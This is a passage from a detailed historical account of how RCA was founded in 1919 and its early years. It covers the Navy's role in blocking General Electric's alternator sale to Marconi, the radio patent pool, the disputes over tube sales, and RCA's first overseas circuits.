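The Navy also heard about the sale from General Electric. On February 25 the Navy's engineering bureau had asked to borrow Alexanderson to steady the speed of the German alternator at Sayville. During the war General Electric would have sent him at once, but some of its executives now suspected the Navy of trying to get the company's designs for nothing. On March 29 Owen D. Young, the company's vice president and general counsel, wrote to Franklin Roosevelt, who was running the department while Daniels was in Europe. Young said that the company wanted to help but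 was also negotiating a large sale to the Marconi companies, more or less inviting the Navy to object before the sale was made.

Roosevelt replied on April 4. He asked General Electric to confer with the department "before reaching any final agreement" with Marconi, and proposed a meeting in Washington on April 11.

Rather than wait, Hooper telephoned Edwards on April 5 or 6 and asked him to hold up the contract and arrange an earlier meeting in New York. At about the same time, the Swedish minister in Washington hurried to see Bullard. Sweden wanted a single alternator so that it could communicate with the United States without British help, and it would have had to wait behind an order for 24.

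### The meeting in New York

Hooper's article in Radio Broadcast dates the meeting to April 7. Howeth and Merrill both describe two meetings, on April 7 and 8. General Electric's correspondence points to a single meeting on April 8, at its offices at 120 Broadway. Bullard and Hooper seem to have spent the evening of April 7 on the train from Washington, where Hooper went over the argument with the admiral again.

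Bullard spoke first. He said that American firms in the Far East had had their messages delayed on foreign cables. He wanted a kind of Monroe Doctrine for radio, under which Americans would control it throughout their part of the world. He said that if General Electric sold its alternators to either Marconi company, Britain would have a near monopoly of world communications.

Young questioned him closely. General Electric had spent a great deal on the alternator, and the Marconi companies were the only large prospective customers. General Electric also did not usually compete with companies that bought its machines. Hooper worried at first that Young was trying to demolish the argument, but then decided that Young was helping Bullard develop it.

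So far the Navy had only asked General Electric to give something up. Hooper later said he had left out the rest of his plan because he wanted the company to propose it. But when Charles Coffin, the chairman, joined the group after lunch, Hooper explained it himself. Under his plan, General Electric would create an American operating company, which would buy the alternators. The Navy would do all it properly could to get that company a monopoly of long-distance radio. It could also offer the patents it had bought from Federal Telegraph and those the government had seized from the Germans.

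According to Howeth, the meeting produced no plan for selling the alternators, and the idea of an operating company came up a few days later, when Young visited Washington to ask what he should do with them. Hooper's article and a May 13 report by A. G. Davis, the head of General Electric's patent department, both place the suggestion at the New York meeting, though Davis credits Bullard with the suggestion. Davis attended the meeting and wrote his report five weeks later, so he is probably right about the date.

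General Electric suspended its talks with Marconi on April 7, the day before the meeting, and formally ended them on April 9 without saying why. Young had raised financial considerations himself, and the Navy had answered them by promising a new customer, so it is hard to believe Hooper, who praised Young in Radio Broadcast for acting out of patriotism, "totally regardless of financial considerations." Several of Young's colleagues were also tired of bargaining with Marconi and glad to have a respectable reason to stop.

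Hooper claimed no credit for himself in the article beyond the "original suggestion." Young told the magazine's editors that this was too modest, and that the idea and most of the persistence had been Hooper's. (By 1922 RCA badly needed the Navy's goodwill, but there is no sign that Young was wrong.)

### The message from President Wilson

Young also said that Bullard had taken him aside during the lunch break and told him, as a "state secret," that President Wilson personally wanted General Electric not to sell the alternator to the Marconi companies. If so, RCA owed its existence to a presidential request. Most of the evidence was recorded well after the event, and the witnesses disagree.

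None of the participants mentioned Wilson's message in public for ten years. In January 1921 Young testified to a Senate committee about the meeting and left the message out. Hooper's 1922 description of the meeting does not mention Wilson. In October 1923 Bullard wrote in the *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute that the sale first came to his official notice a few days after he reached his office in Washington. By then he had left Paris, where the President was supposed to have told him about it.

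The story came out in 1929, after Wilson and Bullard had died, when a Senate committee was questioning RCA's position. Cary Grayson, Wilson's doctor, testified about a breakfast in Paris in March 1919. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, received a telegram at the table and remarked on the importance of the world's radio system. On a drive afterwards, Wilson asked Grayson to remind him to tell the Navy or Bullard that he had an important message for Young about protecting American rights in radio. Young gave his own account the same year. The story was convenient for RCA because it let the company say that its founding had been the government's idea.

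Young told the story again on February 5, 1937, to the historian Gleason Archer. Howeth prints two passages from Archer's book that are hard to reconcile. In one, Bullard arrives with Hooper and says straight away that the President has sent him. In the other, he tells Young this privately during a lull on April 8. In August 1944, 25 years after the negotiations, Young told another historian, Rupert Maclaurin, that Bullard had brought up the President's concern when he arrived at Young's office.

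Young was at least consistent about Wilson's reasoning. He said Wilson believed that international influence would depend on shipping, petroleum and communications. Britain led in shipping and the United States in petroleum, so radio could decide which country had more influence. These ideas were certainly circulating in Paris. In February, Walter Rogers, the American delegation's communications expert, had given Wilson a paper on British control of the cables and the possibilities of high-power radio.

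Hooper remembered a much vaguer message from the President. In his account, he explained the alternator sale to Bullard in Washington a few days before the meeting. Bullard replied that the President had sent word through Grayson that there was something important in the radio situation and that Bullard should look into it. Neither Grayson nor Bullard had known what the President meant, but Bullard now decided it must be the alternators.

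Hooper wanted recognition for his part in founding RCA, so he was not a neutral witness either. But his version fits what Bullard wrote in 1923. It also explains why Bullard, who had been back at work since March 31, had not already contacted Young. If Bullard, an admiral, had been carrying a message from the President to Young, he is unlikely to have waited for a lieutenant commander to tell him what it was about.

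Archer accepted Young's account, and so did Young's biographers, Josephine and Everett Case. Howeth admits that no record of Bullard's instructions survives, but he thinks Bullard received some, "possibly secret ones." He stresses the word "official" in Bullard's 1923 statement, which leaves open whether Bullard had heard about the sale unofficially. He also reads Roosevelt's letter of April 4 as a sign that the department was acting on a directive to protect American radio. But Roosevelt was answering a letter in which Young had just told him about the sale, so he did not need the President's direction to ask for a meeting.

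According to the historian Arthur Link, who had Grayson's diary, it does not mention the episode. Wilson probably did say something to Grayson about radio, but he is much less likely to have known about the alternator contract. Bullard seems to have added that part himself. Young could have asked for confirmation, but there is no sign that he did.

### The draft charter

General Electric now had no buyer for its expensive alternator. Howeth says the company had spent more than $1 million on it, while Edwards estimated $550,000 that June, with none of it recovered. Alexanderson thought the longest wavelengths had room for only about a dozen first-class stations, which would limit the market. Demand was also likely to be brief, because the company's own engineers expected vacuum tubes to replace alternators within a few years.

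An operating company would solve the problem, but Young wanted a government guarantee before he raised the money. Soon after the New York meeting, he asked Bullard and Hooper what they meant by a partnership between the government and General Electric, and Hooper remembered an appointment in his own office and left.

E. H. Loftin, the naval officer who later chaired the board on wartime patent claims, had written a draft agreement by April 10. The two sides revised it until early May. (Howeth says they finished on May 30, but Daniels was already discussing the agreement with General Electric on May 23.) They planned to submit it to Congress, which would also give the new company a federal charter.

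According to Howeth, the Navy promised to urge Congress to give the company a monopoly on low-frequency radio, which then meant long-distance radio. The government and General Electric would cross-license their patents, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings.

The promise of a monopoly appears in the April drafts but not in the last one, dated May 3. General Electric removed it after consulting a New York lawyer, although the Navy's officers were willing to defend it before Congress. The company showed better political judgment than the officers, because a House committee had voted unanimously in January to drop the Navy's own monopoly and was unlikely to want one for General Electric.

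The final draft still gave the company a large head start:

- The government would permanently assign it enough wavelengths and protect them from interference.
- It would receive the government's radio patents, including those on the Poulsen arc.
- The Navy would not let Federal Telegraph use those patents for long-distance work unless the company agreed.

Americans also had to hold at least 80 percent of the company's voting stock, and only American citizens could work as operators at its stations in the United States. Both the company and General Electric needed the Navy's written consent before making any radio agreement with a foreign company or government. Government messages would go first, at no more than 75 percent of the commercial rate, until they reached a tenth of the company's business. The government's representative on the board could speak but not vote. The Navy would continue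 to handle traffic between ships and the shore as long as it kept its coastal stations.

The draft also let the government buy the company's long-distance business at any time. The government would pay $5 million plus a 5 percent royalty for the long-distance patents and goodwill, and a fair price for the rest of that business. Daniels could therefore have signed the draft without ruling out government ownership later.

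Roosevelt insisted on deleting one sentence from the draft, which said that General Electric formed the company at the government's suggestion. Bullard, Hooper and Young all asked him to keep it, but he knew that Daniels had never approved any such suggestion.

### Daniels delays

Roosevelt was nevertheless ready to sign as acting secretary, and General Electric hoped he would do so before Daniels came home. Bullard drafted a cable asking the chief of naval operations in Paris for authority to proceed. Roosevelt thought a request might cause a long delay, so he reworded the cable, signed it and sent it only "for information."

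Hooper spoiled this plan, perhaps without meaning to. He cabled a description of the agreement to his superior, Admiral Griffin, and asked for instructions. Griffin, who was in Europe, took the cable to Daniels, and Daniels ordered everyone to wait.

On May 23 Daniels told General Electric's representatives that he saw value in the agreement but disliked the appearance of monopoly. He still preferred government ownership, though he doubted Congress would accept it. Howeth writes that Daniels believed he had full authority to sign, but according to another account, he doubted he could sign without Congress. Either way, he wanted to consult the cabinet and congressional leaders first.

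Howeth blames Daniels for failing to support his subordinates. This seems unfair. Daniels had wanted to stop the sale to Marconi, but he had not asked anyone to design a private company with a privileged position. His officers designed one while he was abroad, even though his stated policy at the time was government ownership. He was also already in trouble with Congress for buying stations without its permission. In June Hooper told one of Young's assistants that Daniels would not act until he was sure of the House committee's support.

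General Electric was losing patience. On June 30 Davis urged the Navy either to endorse Bullard's promises or to leave the company free to sell to its "natural customers," meaning Marconi.

Hooper responded to this danger by telling Young on July 15 that the Navy would remove the alternator from New Brunswick before American Marconi got the station back. Young pointed out that commercial radio traffic with Europe would stop. Hooper agreed, and added that no other station could take over the work. The threat gave American Marconi a strong reason to join General Electric's new company.

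Daniels met both companies on July 21. He agreed to leave the alternator where it was but would not commit himself on the charter. Hooper remembered telling Young in the corridor afterwards that he was better off without a charter, because General Electric had the patents and the alternators, would have the stations if it took over American Marconi, and was at least two years ahead of any competitor. Young, he recalled, said that settled it. Howeth places a similar conversation after the May meeting and says only that Hooper expected the company to pay dividends.

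On July 24 Daniels wrote to Congress, again asking for a government monopoly on transoceanic radio. The next day General Electric signed its main agreement with American Marconi.

### Buying out British Marconi

Nally had already written in his diary for April 25 that he suspected General Electric was about to enter the business, and that the only solution he could see was to buy out the British interest in his own company. When he asked Hooper what was going on, Hooper told him that American Marconi's American directors were not to blame but that foreign control had to end. Hooper then suggested to Young that the new company take on American Marconi's staff intact. General Electric could build radio equipment but had no experience running a radio service.

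Under the agreement of July 25, General Electric would set up the new corporation and buy British Marconi's shares in American Marconi. The corporation would then take over American Marconi's business. Davis and Nally sailed for England at the end of July to negotiate with Godfrey Isaacs, British Marconi's managing director. Isaacs first met them on August 5 and they had an agreement a month later, although Howeth says that the talks lasted two months.

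Howeth thinks the fear that Congress might ban foreign control of American stations helped persuade British Marconi. But Isaacs had more immediate problems. American Marconi had already sold its coastal stations, the Navy still held its high-power ones, and most of their equipment was out of date. The Navy had made it plain that the company would not get better equipment while the British owned part of it.

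British Marconi also needed alternators for its own stations but was short of money to re-equip them. The British government was little help, since it had just decided to use arcs in the first two stations of its planned radio chain across the empire and to have Cyril Elwell build them instead of Marconi.

Isaacs still got a very good price. American Marconi's shares had sold for about $4.50 in New York in May, and Davis offered $5. Isaacs asked for £2, or $8.40 at the exchange rate he wanted, and pointed out that the shares were trading in London at more than 32 shillings (£1.60). He also asked why British Marconi couldn't keep a stake in the new company. Young cabled that Washington would not let it keep any. This strengthened Isaacs's bargaining position, because General Electric now had to buy every share British Marconi held.

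On September 5 General Electric agreed to pay $2,212,738 for 364,826 shares, or about $6.07 each. That was after deducting $735,000 that British Marconi owed it for the right to use its radio patents in the British Empire. Without the deduction, the shares cost about $8.08 each. (Merrill's figure of $3.5 million is too high either way.)

Howeth calls these the controlling shares, but they were only about 18 percent of American Marconi's stock, and British Marconi had already promised the US government not to vote them. British Marconi's influence came partly from other foreign investors, who together with it held about two-thirds of the stock. Many of them followed Isaacs's lead. General Electric paid well above the New York price mainly because Washington saw this block as foreign control.

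British Marconi also got access to the alternator after all. Davis and Young had warned Bullard in July that they would probably have to sell the company some alternators, and Bullard said only that he hoped they would not sell them "all over the world." By 1921 one was in place at Marconi's station at Carnarvon in Wales.

Under the agreement of September 5, British Marconi would hand over its shares only if American Marconi's stockholders approved the merger by January 1, 1920. Isaacs had promised to urge the foreign stockholders to vote for it, and he now said he was relying on Nally becoming president of the new company. This made officials in Washington suspect that Marconi was taking over General Electric's radio business instead of the other way around. To reassure them, Young agreed to serve as chairman, a role he expected to be temporary.

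The stockholders met in Jersey City on November 20. They approved the merger by 1,192,092 votes to 6.

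## RCA's charter, patent pool and first quarrels with the Navy, 1919–1922

RCA was incorporated in Delaware on October 17, 1919, as an ordinary private corporation, a month before American Marconi's stockholders voted to sell it their business. In the spring of 1919, Navy officers had drafted an agreement with General Electric that would have gone to Congress and bound both sides, but nobody signed it. The government's only protection was therefore what RCA chose to write into its own charter and by-laws.

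### Votes and shares

Howeth lists three articles of incorporation that concerned the government. Every director and officer had to be an American citizen. Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 percent of the stock, and their shares had "Foreign Share Certificate" printed on them. The government could take part in running the company as far as the directors thought advisable.

The foreign limit matched the rule in the unsigned draft, and later radio laws copied the figure. Aitken describes it as a limit on voting, which makes more sense than a limit on ownership. Foreigners other than British Marconi had owned nearly half of American Marconi, and each of their shares became one common and one preferred share in RCA. Unless many of them had already sold their shares, they owned about 30 percent of RCA from the start, and a voting limit let them collect dividends on all their shares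 while voting only some of them.

RCA could issue five million preferred shares with a face value of $5 each and five million common shares with no face value. The preferred shares represented tangible property and paid a 7 percent dividend. The common shares represented patents and goodwill, and nobody expected them to pay anything for years. Both kinds carried equal voting rights.

American Marconi's stockholders were due two million shares of each kind, but the number of preferred shares depended on an appraisal of the company's assets. RCA received American Marconi's patents, its high-power stations, a contract to maintain the radios on 400 Shipping Board vessels, a publishing business and three-eighths of the South American venture. American Marconi kept its claims for past patent infringement and survived as a legal shell to pursue them.

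General Electric received two million common shares in RCA for its present and future radio patents. It also exchanged the shares it had bought from British Marconi for RCA stock, and received more preferred shares for the money it had spent. Howeth puts this last block at 135,174 shares and Aitken at 235,174. Aitken's figure fits better with Young's 1921 testimony that General Electric had contributed a little over $3 million. In all, General Electric held slightly less than half the votes.

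It also agreed to supply RCA with 12 alternators, half as many as Marconi had wanted, at $127,000 each, and to take payment in preferred shares.

A license agreement of November 20 let General Electric and RCA use each other's radio patents for 25 years. RCA would be the only seller of General Electric's radio equipment and would not make any itself, so General Electric took over American Marconi's factory at Aldene.

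The first board had four directors from each side. Young became chairman and Nally president, as planned, and Sarnoff became commercial manager. Most of the staff came from American Marconi, and Howeth writes that the only change they noticed was the name on their paychecks.

### Bullard's seat on the board

A by-law provided that RCA "may permit" a government representative "the right of discussion and presentation" at board meetings (Archer, 1938, *History of Radio to 1926*). On January 3, 1920, Nally wrote to ask President Wilson to appoint one.

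In his letter, Nally presented this as a service to the public, but he also mentioned a bill that Navy experts had drafted for a Senate subcommittee to keep foreigners from controlling American radio. The bill exempted companies from some restrictions if, among other things, their by-laws let a naval officer of captain's rank or above attend meetings and speak. RCA probably had that exemption in mind when it wrote its by-law.

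The Navy nominated Bullard, and Wilson approved him on January 14. His job was to "present and discuss informally" the government's views. He was not a director, so he could not vote or block decisions. The words "may permit" also left the directors free to stop inviting him.

The unsigned draft had not given the government's representative a vote either. But it had given the Navy powers outside the boardroom, such as the right to approve agreements with foreign companies, and RCA's charter included none of them.

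Howeth writes that Bullard attended 29 of the 32 board meetings between January 14, 1920, and July 28, 1931. The last date must be wrong, because Bullard was dead by 1929. It is probably a misprint for 1921, which would mean the board met about every two and a half weeks.

Bullard was thus usually present, but Hooper and the Navy's engineering bureau made the protests described below. Bullard later wrote that he was proud to have helped develop "such strong control of radio activities." Howeth says that Bullard and Hooper had both turned down jobs at RCA. According to Aitken, though, people said that Bullard was disappointed not to become president when Nally gave up the post in December 1922. If he did want the job, he had a personal reason to stay on good terms with the directors.

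### Why nobody could sell a triode

RCA had stations and the best transmitter for sending across oceans, but it could not lawfully sell a good modern receiver. The wartime protection from patent suits did not cover sales to the public. The inventor Edwin Armstrong told the Federal Trade Commission that workable apparatus needed "practically all the inventions which were then known."

The old deadlock over the triode remained, with RCA in American Marconi's place. RCA had the Fleming patent, which General Electric could also use, and AT&T had nearly all of de Forest's rights, so each side could stop the other from making even the tube itself. A complete receiver raised further patent problems. General Electric, AT&T and the Navy had rival claims to Armstrong's feedback circuit, and Fessenden's old company, now called International Radio Telegraph, owned the heterodyne, the method of receiving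 continuous waves as an audible beat.

The Fleming patent was due to expire in November 1922, so waiting would have helped AT&T somewhat, but not with the other disputes. For a time RCA got tubes from de Forest, who had kept limited rights to make them.

The lack of tubes was dangerous at sea. A simple crystal detector could receive a spark signal, but it turned continuous-wave Morse into meaningless clicks. The Shipping Board had put arc transmitters, which sent continuous waves, on many of its vessels, so a nearby ship without tubes might be unable to read their distress calls. Some operators bought tubes from makers of doubtful legality, or in Japan.

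In early January 1920 the Navy's engineering bureau wrote to General Electric and AT&T, asking the patent owners to reach some agreement so that "the market can be freely supplied with tubes" and stressing the danger to crews and passengers. Hooper drafted the letter, and the acting chief, A. J. Hepburn, signed it. Hooper later told a Senate committee that the Navy also wanted to buy radio equipment for itself without taking responsibility for the patents, because "we were afraid that we were getting in pretty deep."

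Howeth presents the letter as the start of the agreement that followed, but Aitken thinks the companies would almost certainly have acted without it. In 1918, a Western Electric executive had proposed dividing up the field. On January 5, about when the Navy sent its letter, Davis of General Electric was already giving Young notes for negotiating with AT&T.

The letter was still valuable to the companies, because it let them say the government had asked them to cooperate. AT&T quoted it at length when it announced the deal. Young understood the legal risk unusually well. General Electric had hired him partly to make sure it obeyed a 1911 consent decree, a court order that had settled an antitrust case against it on agreed terms. The companies also described their plans to the attorney general, who said only that they looked like "a good business arrangement."

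### Dividing the field

General Electric and AT&T signed their agreement on July 1, 1920, and extended it the same day to RCA and Western Electric. The companies licensed their patents to one another for particular uses and made many of the licenses exclusive, although unrestricted licenses to all their patents could have solved the tube problem. An exclusive license barred even the patent's owner from that use. AT&T owned the triode patent, for example, but RCA had the exclusive right to use it in radiotelegraphy.

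General Electric and RCA insisted on exclusive rights in radiotelegraphy. AT&T later maintained it would have preferred nonexclusive licenses throughout, but it received a field of its own, radiotelephony over land for paying customers, which protected its wire network from competition. The two sides shared rights to telephony across the ocean. The agreement hardly mentioned broadcasting, and the companies were soon arguing over who could make broadcast transmitters.

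AT&T also paid $2.5 million for half a million RCA shares of each kind. It could have exchanged patents without buying shares, and its president was reluctant to buy them. Aitken concludes that Young would not negotiate without the purchase, because he wanted every important patent owner to have a stake in RCA's success.

The United Fruit Company joined in March 1921 on similar terms. It had radio stations around the Caribbean, and its subsidiary owned the main patent on the crystal detector. United Fruit paid $1 million for 200,000 shares of each kind, dropped a lawsuit against American Marconi and received a seat on the board.

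Westinghouse, General Electric's old rival, took longer to bring in, partly because Hooper was helping it compete. He still thought a monopoly was the efficient way to operate overseas radio, but he told Young in December 1920 that a combination in sales, manufacturing and engineering would be "detrimental to the best interests of the public." Western Electric was losing interest in government orders, and he did not want the Navy to depend on General Electric.

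With Hooper's encouragement, Westinghouse quickly assembled a strong set of patents. In May 1920 it arranged to buy into International Radio Telegraph, which owned the heterodyne patents. In August the Navy let International use the government's patents, including those on the Poulsen arc, in return for the right to use the heterodyne. Hooper had also asked for $250,000, but Westinghouse refused to pay. In November Westinghouse paid $335,000 for a group of patents that included Armstrong's feedback circuit.

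RCA badly wanted the heterodyne. Young had told Alexanderson to find another way to receive signals, but Alexanderson later admitted that "nobody could beat the Fessenden invention." Westinghouse was in a worse position because it could not lawfully sell a receiver with a tube in it, and RCA had already signed exclusive agreements with the main European radio companies.

In September 1920 Young offered Westinghouse 700,000 RCA shares of each kind in exchange for International Radio Telegraph, and in October he raised the offer to a million. The two sides then agreed that RCA would order 60 percent of its patented equipment from General Electric and 40 percent from Westinghouse, apart from the types reserved for Western Electric. This split roughly matched the two companies' relative size in the electrical business.

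The quotas removed much of the reason for General Electric and Westinghouse to compete for RCA's orders, since a better or cheaper design would not win either a larger share. The quotas also made an antitrust case more likely. Davis was worried enough to ask whether RCA could manage without Westinghouse and its patents.

When Young told Hooper about the proposed deal, Hooper suggested getting the government's official agreement first. Young said he would, but had not done so when the companies signed on June 30, 1921. The Navy kept its rights to the heterodyne and the Armstrong patents, but the independent supplier that Hooper had encouraged now belonged to the pool.

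The table shows how the companies had divided the field by then, with each one's approximate share of RCA's stock.

| Company | What it brought | What it received | Share of RCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | Marconi patents, including Fleming's; high-power stations | Exclusive use of the patents in radiotelegraphy; exclusive right to sell the manufacturers' radio equipment, with some exceptions | n/a |
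| General Electric | Alternator; high-vacuum tube research | 60 percent of RCA's orders for patented equipment | 31% |
| Westinghouse | Heterodyne; Armstrong's feedback circuit | 40 percent of those orders | 21% |
| AT&T and Western Electric | De Forest's triode patents | Radiotelephony over land for paying customers; manufacture of radiotelephone transmitters, by AT&T's reading | 10% |
| United Fruit | Crystal detector patent; Caribbean stations | Limited licenses | 4% |

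Individuals, mostly former American Marconi stockholders, owned the remaining third. (Aitken's separate figures for General Electric's common and preferred shares do not add up to his total, but the total fits what it received at RCA's founding.) AT&T's representatives left the board in June 1922, and the company had sold all its shares by early 1923.

### The quarrel over tubes

The Navy had asked for a free supply of tubes. Under the July 1920 agreement, only General Electric could lawfully make triodes for public sale, and only RCA could sell them. RCA ended its arrangement with de Forest.

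RCA then refused to sell tubes to rival radio companies, and would sell them to shipowners only if the owners leased or bought its equipment or paid for its maintenance service. Before 1912, American Marconi had used its coastal stations in much the same way, by turning away messages from ships with another maker's set.

In February 1920 Hooper wrote to thank Young for General Electric's patriotism. On December 11 he wrote to complain that several people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly of radio apparatus and were undoing the efforts of General Electric, Western Electric and AT&T to serve the public.

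Young answered on January 13, 1921, that Hooper was expecting too much too soon. He asked for patience while he taught RCA's staff to cooperate with the government.

Hooper was not satisfied. In his reply of January 17, he went further and said he wanted RCA to sell tubes without restrictions. He argued that RCA might lose some business with ships but would gain tube sales and goodwill, and that it could stay ahead of its rivals by offering better equipment.

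Hooper also objected to RCA's plans on shore. He wrote that Sarnoff and others had returned to the old Marconi idea of a complete chain of coastal stations, which they would pay for with a monopoly of ships' equipment. Hooper wanted two strong companies to compete for this business, with shipowners free to choose between them. He added that RCA's staff were increasingly telling the Navy what equipment it should have.

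Hooper was partly responsible for RCA employing the people he complained about. In 1919 he had suggested that Young take on all of American Marconi's staff, though other naval officers disliked the idea. But when Young complained in 1921 that overseas radio was not making money, Hooper retorted that he had not chosen RCA's managers.

His January letter also threatened that RCA's policy "must inevitably lead to the Department's withdrawal from any agreements now observed by the ..." The threat was weaker than it sounded, because Daniels had never signed the main agreement and RCA already had its stations back. Hooper's papers contain no answer from Young.

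On April 25 the engineering bureau sent another pair of letters to General Electric and AT&T, warning that their agreement might "take on the appearance of furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it." RCA responded by hinting that it would sue commercial users who put its tubes in other companies' equipment. By then the Navy was also losing its claim to speak for the government. In December, during a dispute over radio service to China, Young wrote to the secretary of the navy that he did not know which department had authority over radio.

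RCA's directors finally made some concessions on April 21, 1922. They agreed to license manufacturers that supplied the government, as long as nobody used the equipment to carry paid messages. They also agreed to sell equipment to shipowners and to rival companies that served ships. Rivals could lease shore transmitters of up to two kilowatts if they paid RCA a percentage of their gross business. RCA announced in its magazine that it was "responding to the call of humanitarianism." Howeth thinks no competitor could have survived for long on these terms.

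The Independent Wireless Telegraph Company refused them. When the Fleming patent expired that November, de Forest began making tubes under his remaining rights, which covered sales to amateurs, and sold some to Independent. RCA sued Independent in April 1923, naming de Forest, the original patent owner, as a fellow plaintiff. De Forest declined to take part, and the trial court refused to consider the case without him. An antitrust attack on the whole pool was already beginning, and the Federal Trade Commission would soon report that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the industry, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*.

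Hooper wrote to Young again on June 3, 1922. He said that events had proved him right about the tubes, Westinghouse and China, and that if RCA had listened, the public would not have turned against it. Young replied three days later with warm praise for Hooper's part in founding the company. He admitted that RCA might have made progress "in other ways, and very likely more advantageously," but did not offer to change anything.

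### What the Navy could have asked for

Giving Bullard a vote on the board would not have solved the problem, because the other directors could have outvoted him. Some provisions of the unsigned draft of May 1919 would have been more useful, but not all of them. The government's option to buy RCA's long-distance business, for instance, would have required money from Congress and would not have covered tube manufacturing.

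The Navy's right to approve foreign agreements would have given it real leverage over RCA. RCA could not run an overseas service without such agreements, so the Navy could have held up the next one until RCA sold tubes to its rivals. But this would also have delayed the American overseas service that the Navy had helped to create.

The Navy most needed a clause requiring RCA to sell tubes and license patents to any American company on equal terms. According to Howeth, the plan in the proposed charter was for RCA to hold patents and license them freely to reputable manufacturers. To cover tubes, the clause would also have had to bind General Electric and AT&T, which controlled the patents. It would also have needed a penalty that a court could enforce, because RCA had little reason to fear the Navy's displeasure.

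The best time to demand this was probably January 1920, when the companies were about to negotiate and could benefit from the government's approval. The Navy appealed to them to cooperate but attached no conditions.

The Navy had little else to bargain with. The government owned more than 140 radio patents and offered to license them to any American company that would license its own in return. RCA asked for the government's patents but refused to give the Navy rights to its own, and they reached no agreement. RCA could do without the government's Poulsen arc patents because it had the alternator and would soon have the triode.

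A government right to approve RCA's new corporate partners would also have helped. Hooper had asked Young for roughly this with Westinghouse, but only as a favor. If the government had used such a right to keep Westinghouse out, Westinghouse would still have lacked the right to make triodes. But it would have kept the heterodyne and feedback patents, and RCA might have had to give Westinghouse tube rights to get them.

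## RCA's overseas radio service, 1920–1934

RCA took over its high-power stations from the Navy on March 1, 1920, and opened a commercial telegraph service to Britain the same day. The Navy's officers had wanted an American company to run this business.

### The first circuits

According to Aitken, only two of the stations had reasonably good transmitters. New Brunswick had its alternator, and Tuckerton, which RCA had acquired from a French company, had its wartime arc. The stations at Marion, Massachusetts, and Bolinas, California, still used Marconi's timed spark, which approximated a continuous wave.

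New Brunswick exchanged messages with British Marconi's station at Carnarvon and, from December, with France. Once it had alternators, Marion opened circuits with Norway in May and Germany in August.

Service across the Pacific was harder to establish. RCA resumed the service between California and Hawaii on March 1 with the old equipment. Howeth writes that a circuit with Japan soon followed, but the engineer Lloyd Espenschied later recalled that Marconi's spark station in Hawaii had never sustained a commercial service with Japan. RCA probably couldn't offer a dependable service to Japan until it had new transmitters.

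In December 1920 RCA carried more than a million paid words. An ordinary telegram from New York to Britain cost 18 cents a word by radio and 25 cents by cable, and newspapers paid only 5 cents by radio. The cables were also congested. RCA's *Why America Leads In Radio* (1924) claimed that competition from the company had caused "a general reduction in trans-oceanic rates." Customers who switched to radio saved 28 percent at the ordinary rate, but this does not show that the cable companies lowered their prices.

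RCA lost $45,728 on its operations up to the end of 1920 and made more than $400,000 in 1921. That profit was far less than the 7 percent dividend on its preferred shares, about $1.4 million a year, which RCA would have to start paying in 1923.

RCA's revenue from overseas radio grew slowly, from $2.1 million in 1921 to an average of about $4.25 million a year from 1929 to 1932, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). Meanwhile, broadcasting created a huge market for receivers, and RCA's equipment sales rose from $1.5 million in 1921 to about $50 million in 1924. Within five years of RCA's founding, the overseas service the Navy cared about was a small part of the company.

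### Exclusive agreements

An overseas station needs a partner abroad to exchange messages with. RCA reached a traffic agreement with British Marconi before the end of 1919 and made others with operators in Norway, Poland, Germany and France by the end of 1921. Hooper complained that RCA was making exclusive contracts, which would leave any other American company without partners.

In 1920 Westinghouse's new radio subsidiary sent its president, Samuel Kintner, to Europe to sign up partners, but Young had already secured the main ones for RCA. In 1923 the Federal Trade Commission reported, as quoted in Radio Broadcast, that RCA had "a virtual monopoly in the field of international communication" and controlled every American high-power station except those the government owned.

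Besides a traffic agreement, British Marconi got the exclusive right to the Alexanderson system throughout the British Empire and in the European countries where its affiliates held exclusive concessions. RCA was free to compete with it in "neutral territory" such as Sweden and Poland, and sold alternators to both governments. The Navy had forced British Marconi out of American radio, but RCA and British Marconi then divided much of the rest of the world between them.

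The government also helped RCA get these agreements. In October 1921 Hooper was in France, inspecting the Lafayette station near Bordeaux before the French took it over. At the State Department's request, he helped persuade the French authorities that they would have to deal with RCA if they wanted an American partner. By then he had been complaining to Young for ten months about RCA's monopoly of equipment.

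Hooper still held to the Monroe Doctrine of radio that Bullard had presented to General Electric in 1919. According to Aitken, Hooper also expected American companies to act as independently as possible in the rest of the world. He accepted ordinary traffic agreements, but told Young in December 1921 that exclusive ones could only lead to an international pool that would subordinate each country's interests to the group's.

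### The South American consortium

The first test of this doctrine was South America, where the Americans had started early and then lost several years. In 1918 Nally, who was then also president of the joint venture between Federal Telegraph and the Marconi companies, arranged with the Argentine government to build a station. When Nally came home, Daniels told him he would not favor any stations built by the venture. Todd suggested that Nally build in Argentina anyway and exchange messages with a naval station planned for Monroe, North Carolina, but Nally refused.

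By the time RCA inherited American Marconi's share of the venture, French and German companies had concessions in Argentina, and British Marconi had established itself in Brazil. Daniels's campaign for a government monopoly had therefore helped Europeans enter the region Hooper most wanted to keep them out of.

Young thought no South American country had enough traffic for several competing stations. In the fall of 1921 he negotiated an agreement under which RCA, British Marconi, France's Compagnie Générale and Germany's Telefunken put all their South American radio rights into a trust, in equal shares. The trustees would set up a company in each country to build a station and run overseas service. A committee with one member from each of the four companies would control each station. The South American countries had no seats on the committees or among the trustees.

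Each company named two trustees, and RCA also named the chairman, who had to be a prominent American with no connection to RCA. The chairman could break ties and veto any majority decision he considered unfair to the minority. Aitken concludes that the trustees could do nothing without American approval, and Howeth concludes that RCA controlled the consortium.

This is nearly right, but the veto could only block decisions. To pass one, RCA's two trustees needed the support of two others, and the chairman could then break the tie. RCA therefore needed one partner on its side, while the three Europeans could not safely act against it even if they all agreed. The Europeans also had to rely on the chairman's fairness, since RCA had chosen him.

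Accounts differ on whether the Navy approved. Howeth says that Hooper and Bullard thought a single company was the best solution and that the Navy approved it. Aitken quotes letters in which Hooper objects. In October 1922 Hooper was still telling Young that the United States needed its own stations in South America. In December 1923 the acting secretary of the navy, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., wrote to the secretary of state that the trust "cannot be considered a bona fide American interest" deserving the government's protection. Hooper may have accepted the plan at first and then turned against it, but the letters are better evidence of the Navy's settled view than Howeth's summary.

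The State and Commerce Departments supported RCA, and the consortium went ahead. Young replied to Hooper that the Europeans' activities in South America were ultimately subject to American control, so the region already had a Monroe Doctrine of radio. He expected the Argentine station to open in 1923 and the Brazilian ones in 1924. Hooper's alternative would have required the French and Germans to give up their existing concessions, and he does not seem to have had a way to force them to do so.

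### The dispute over China

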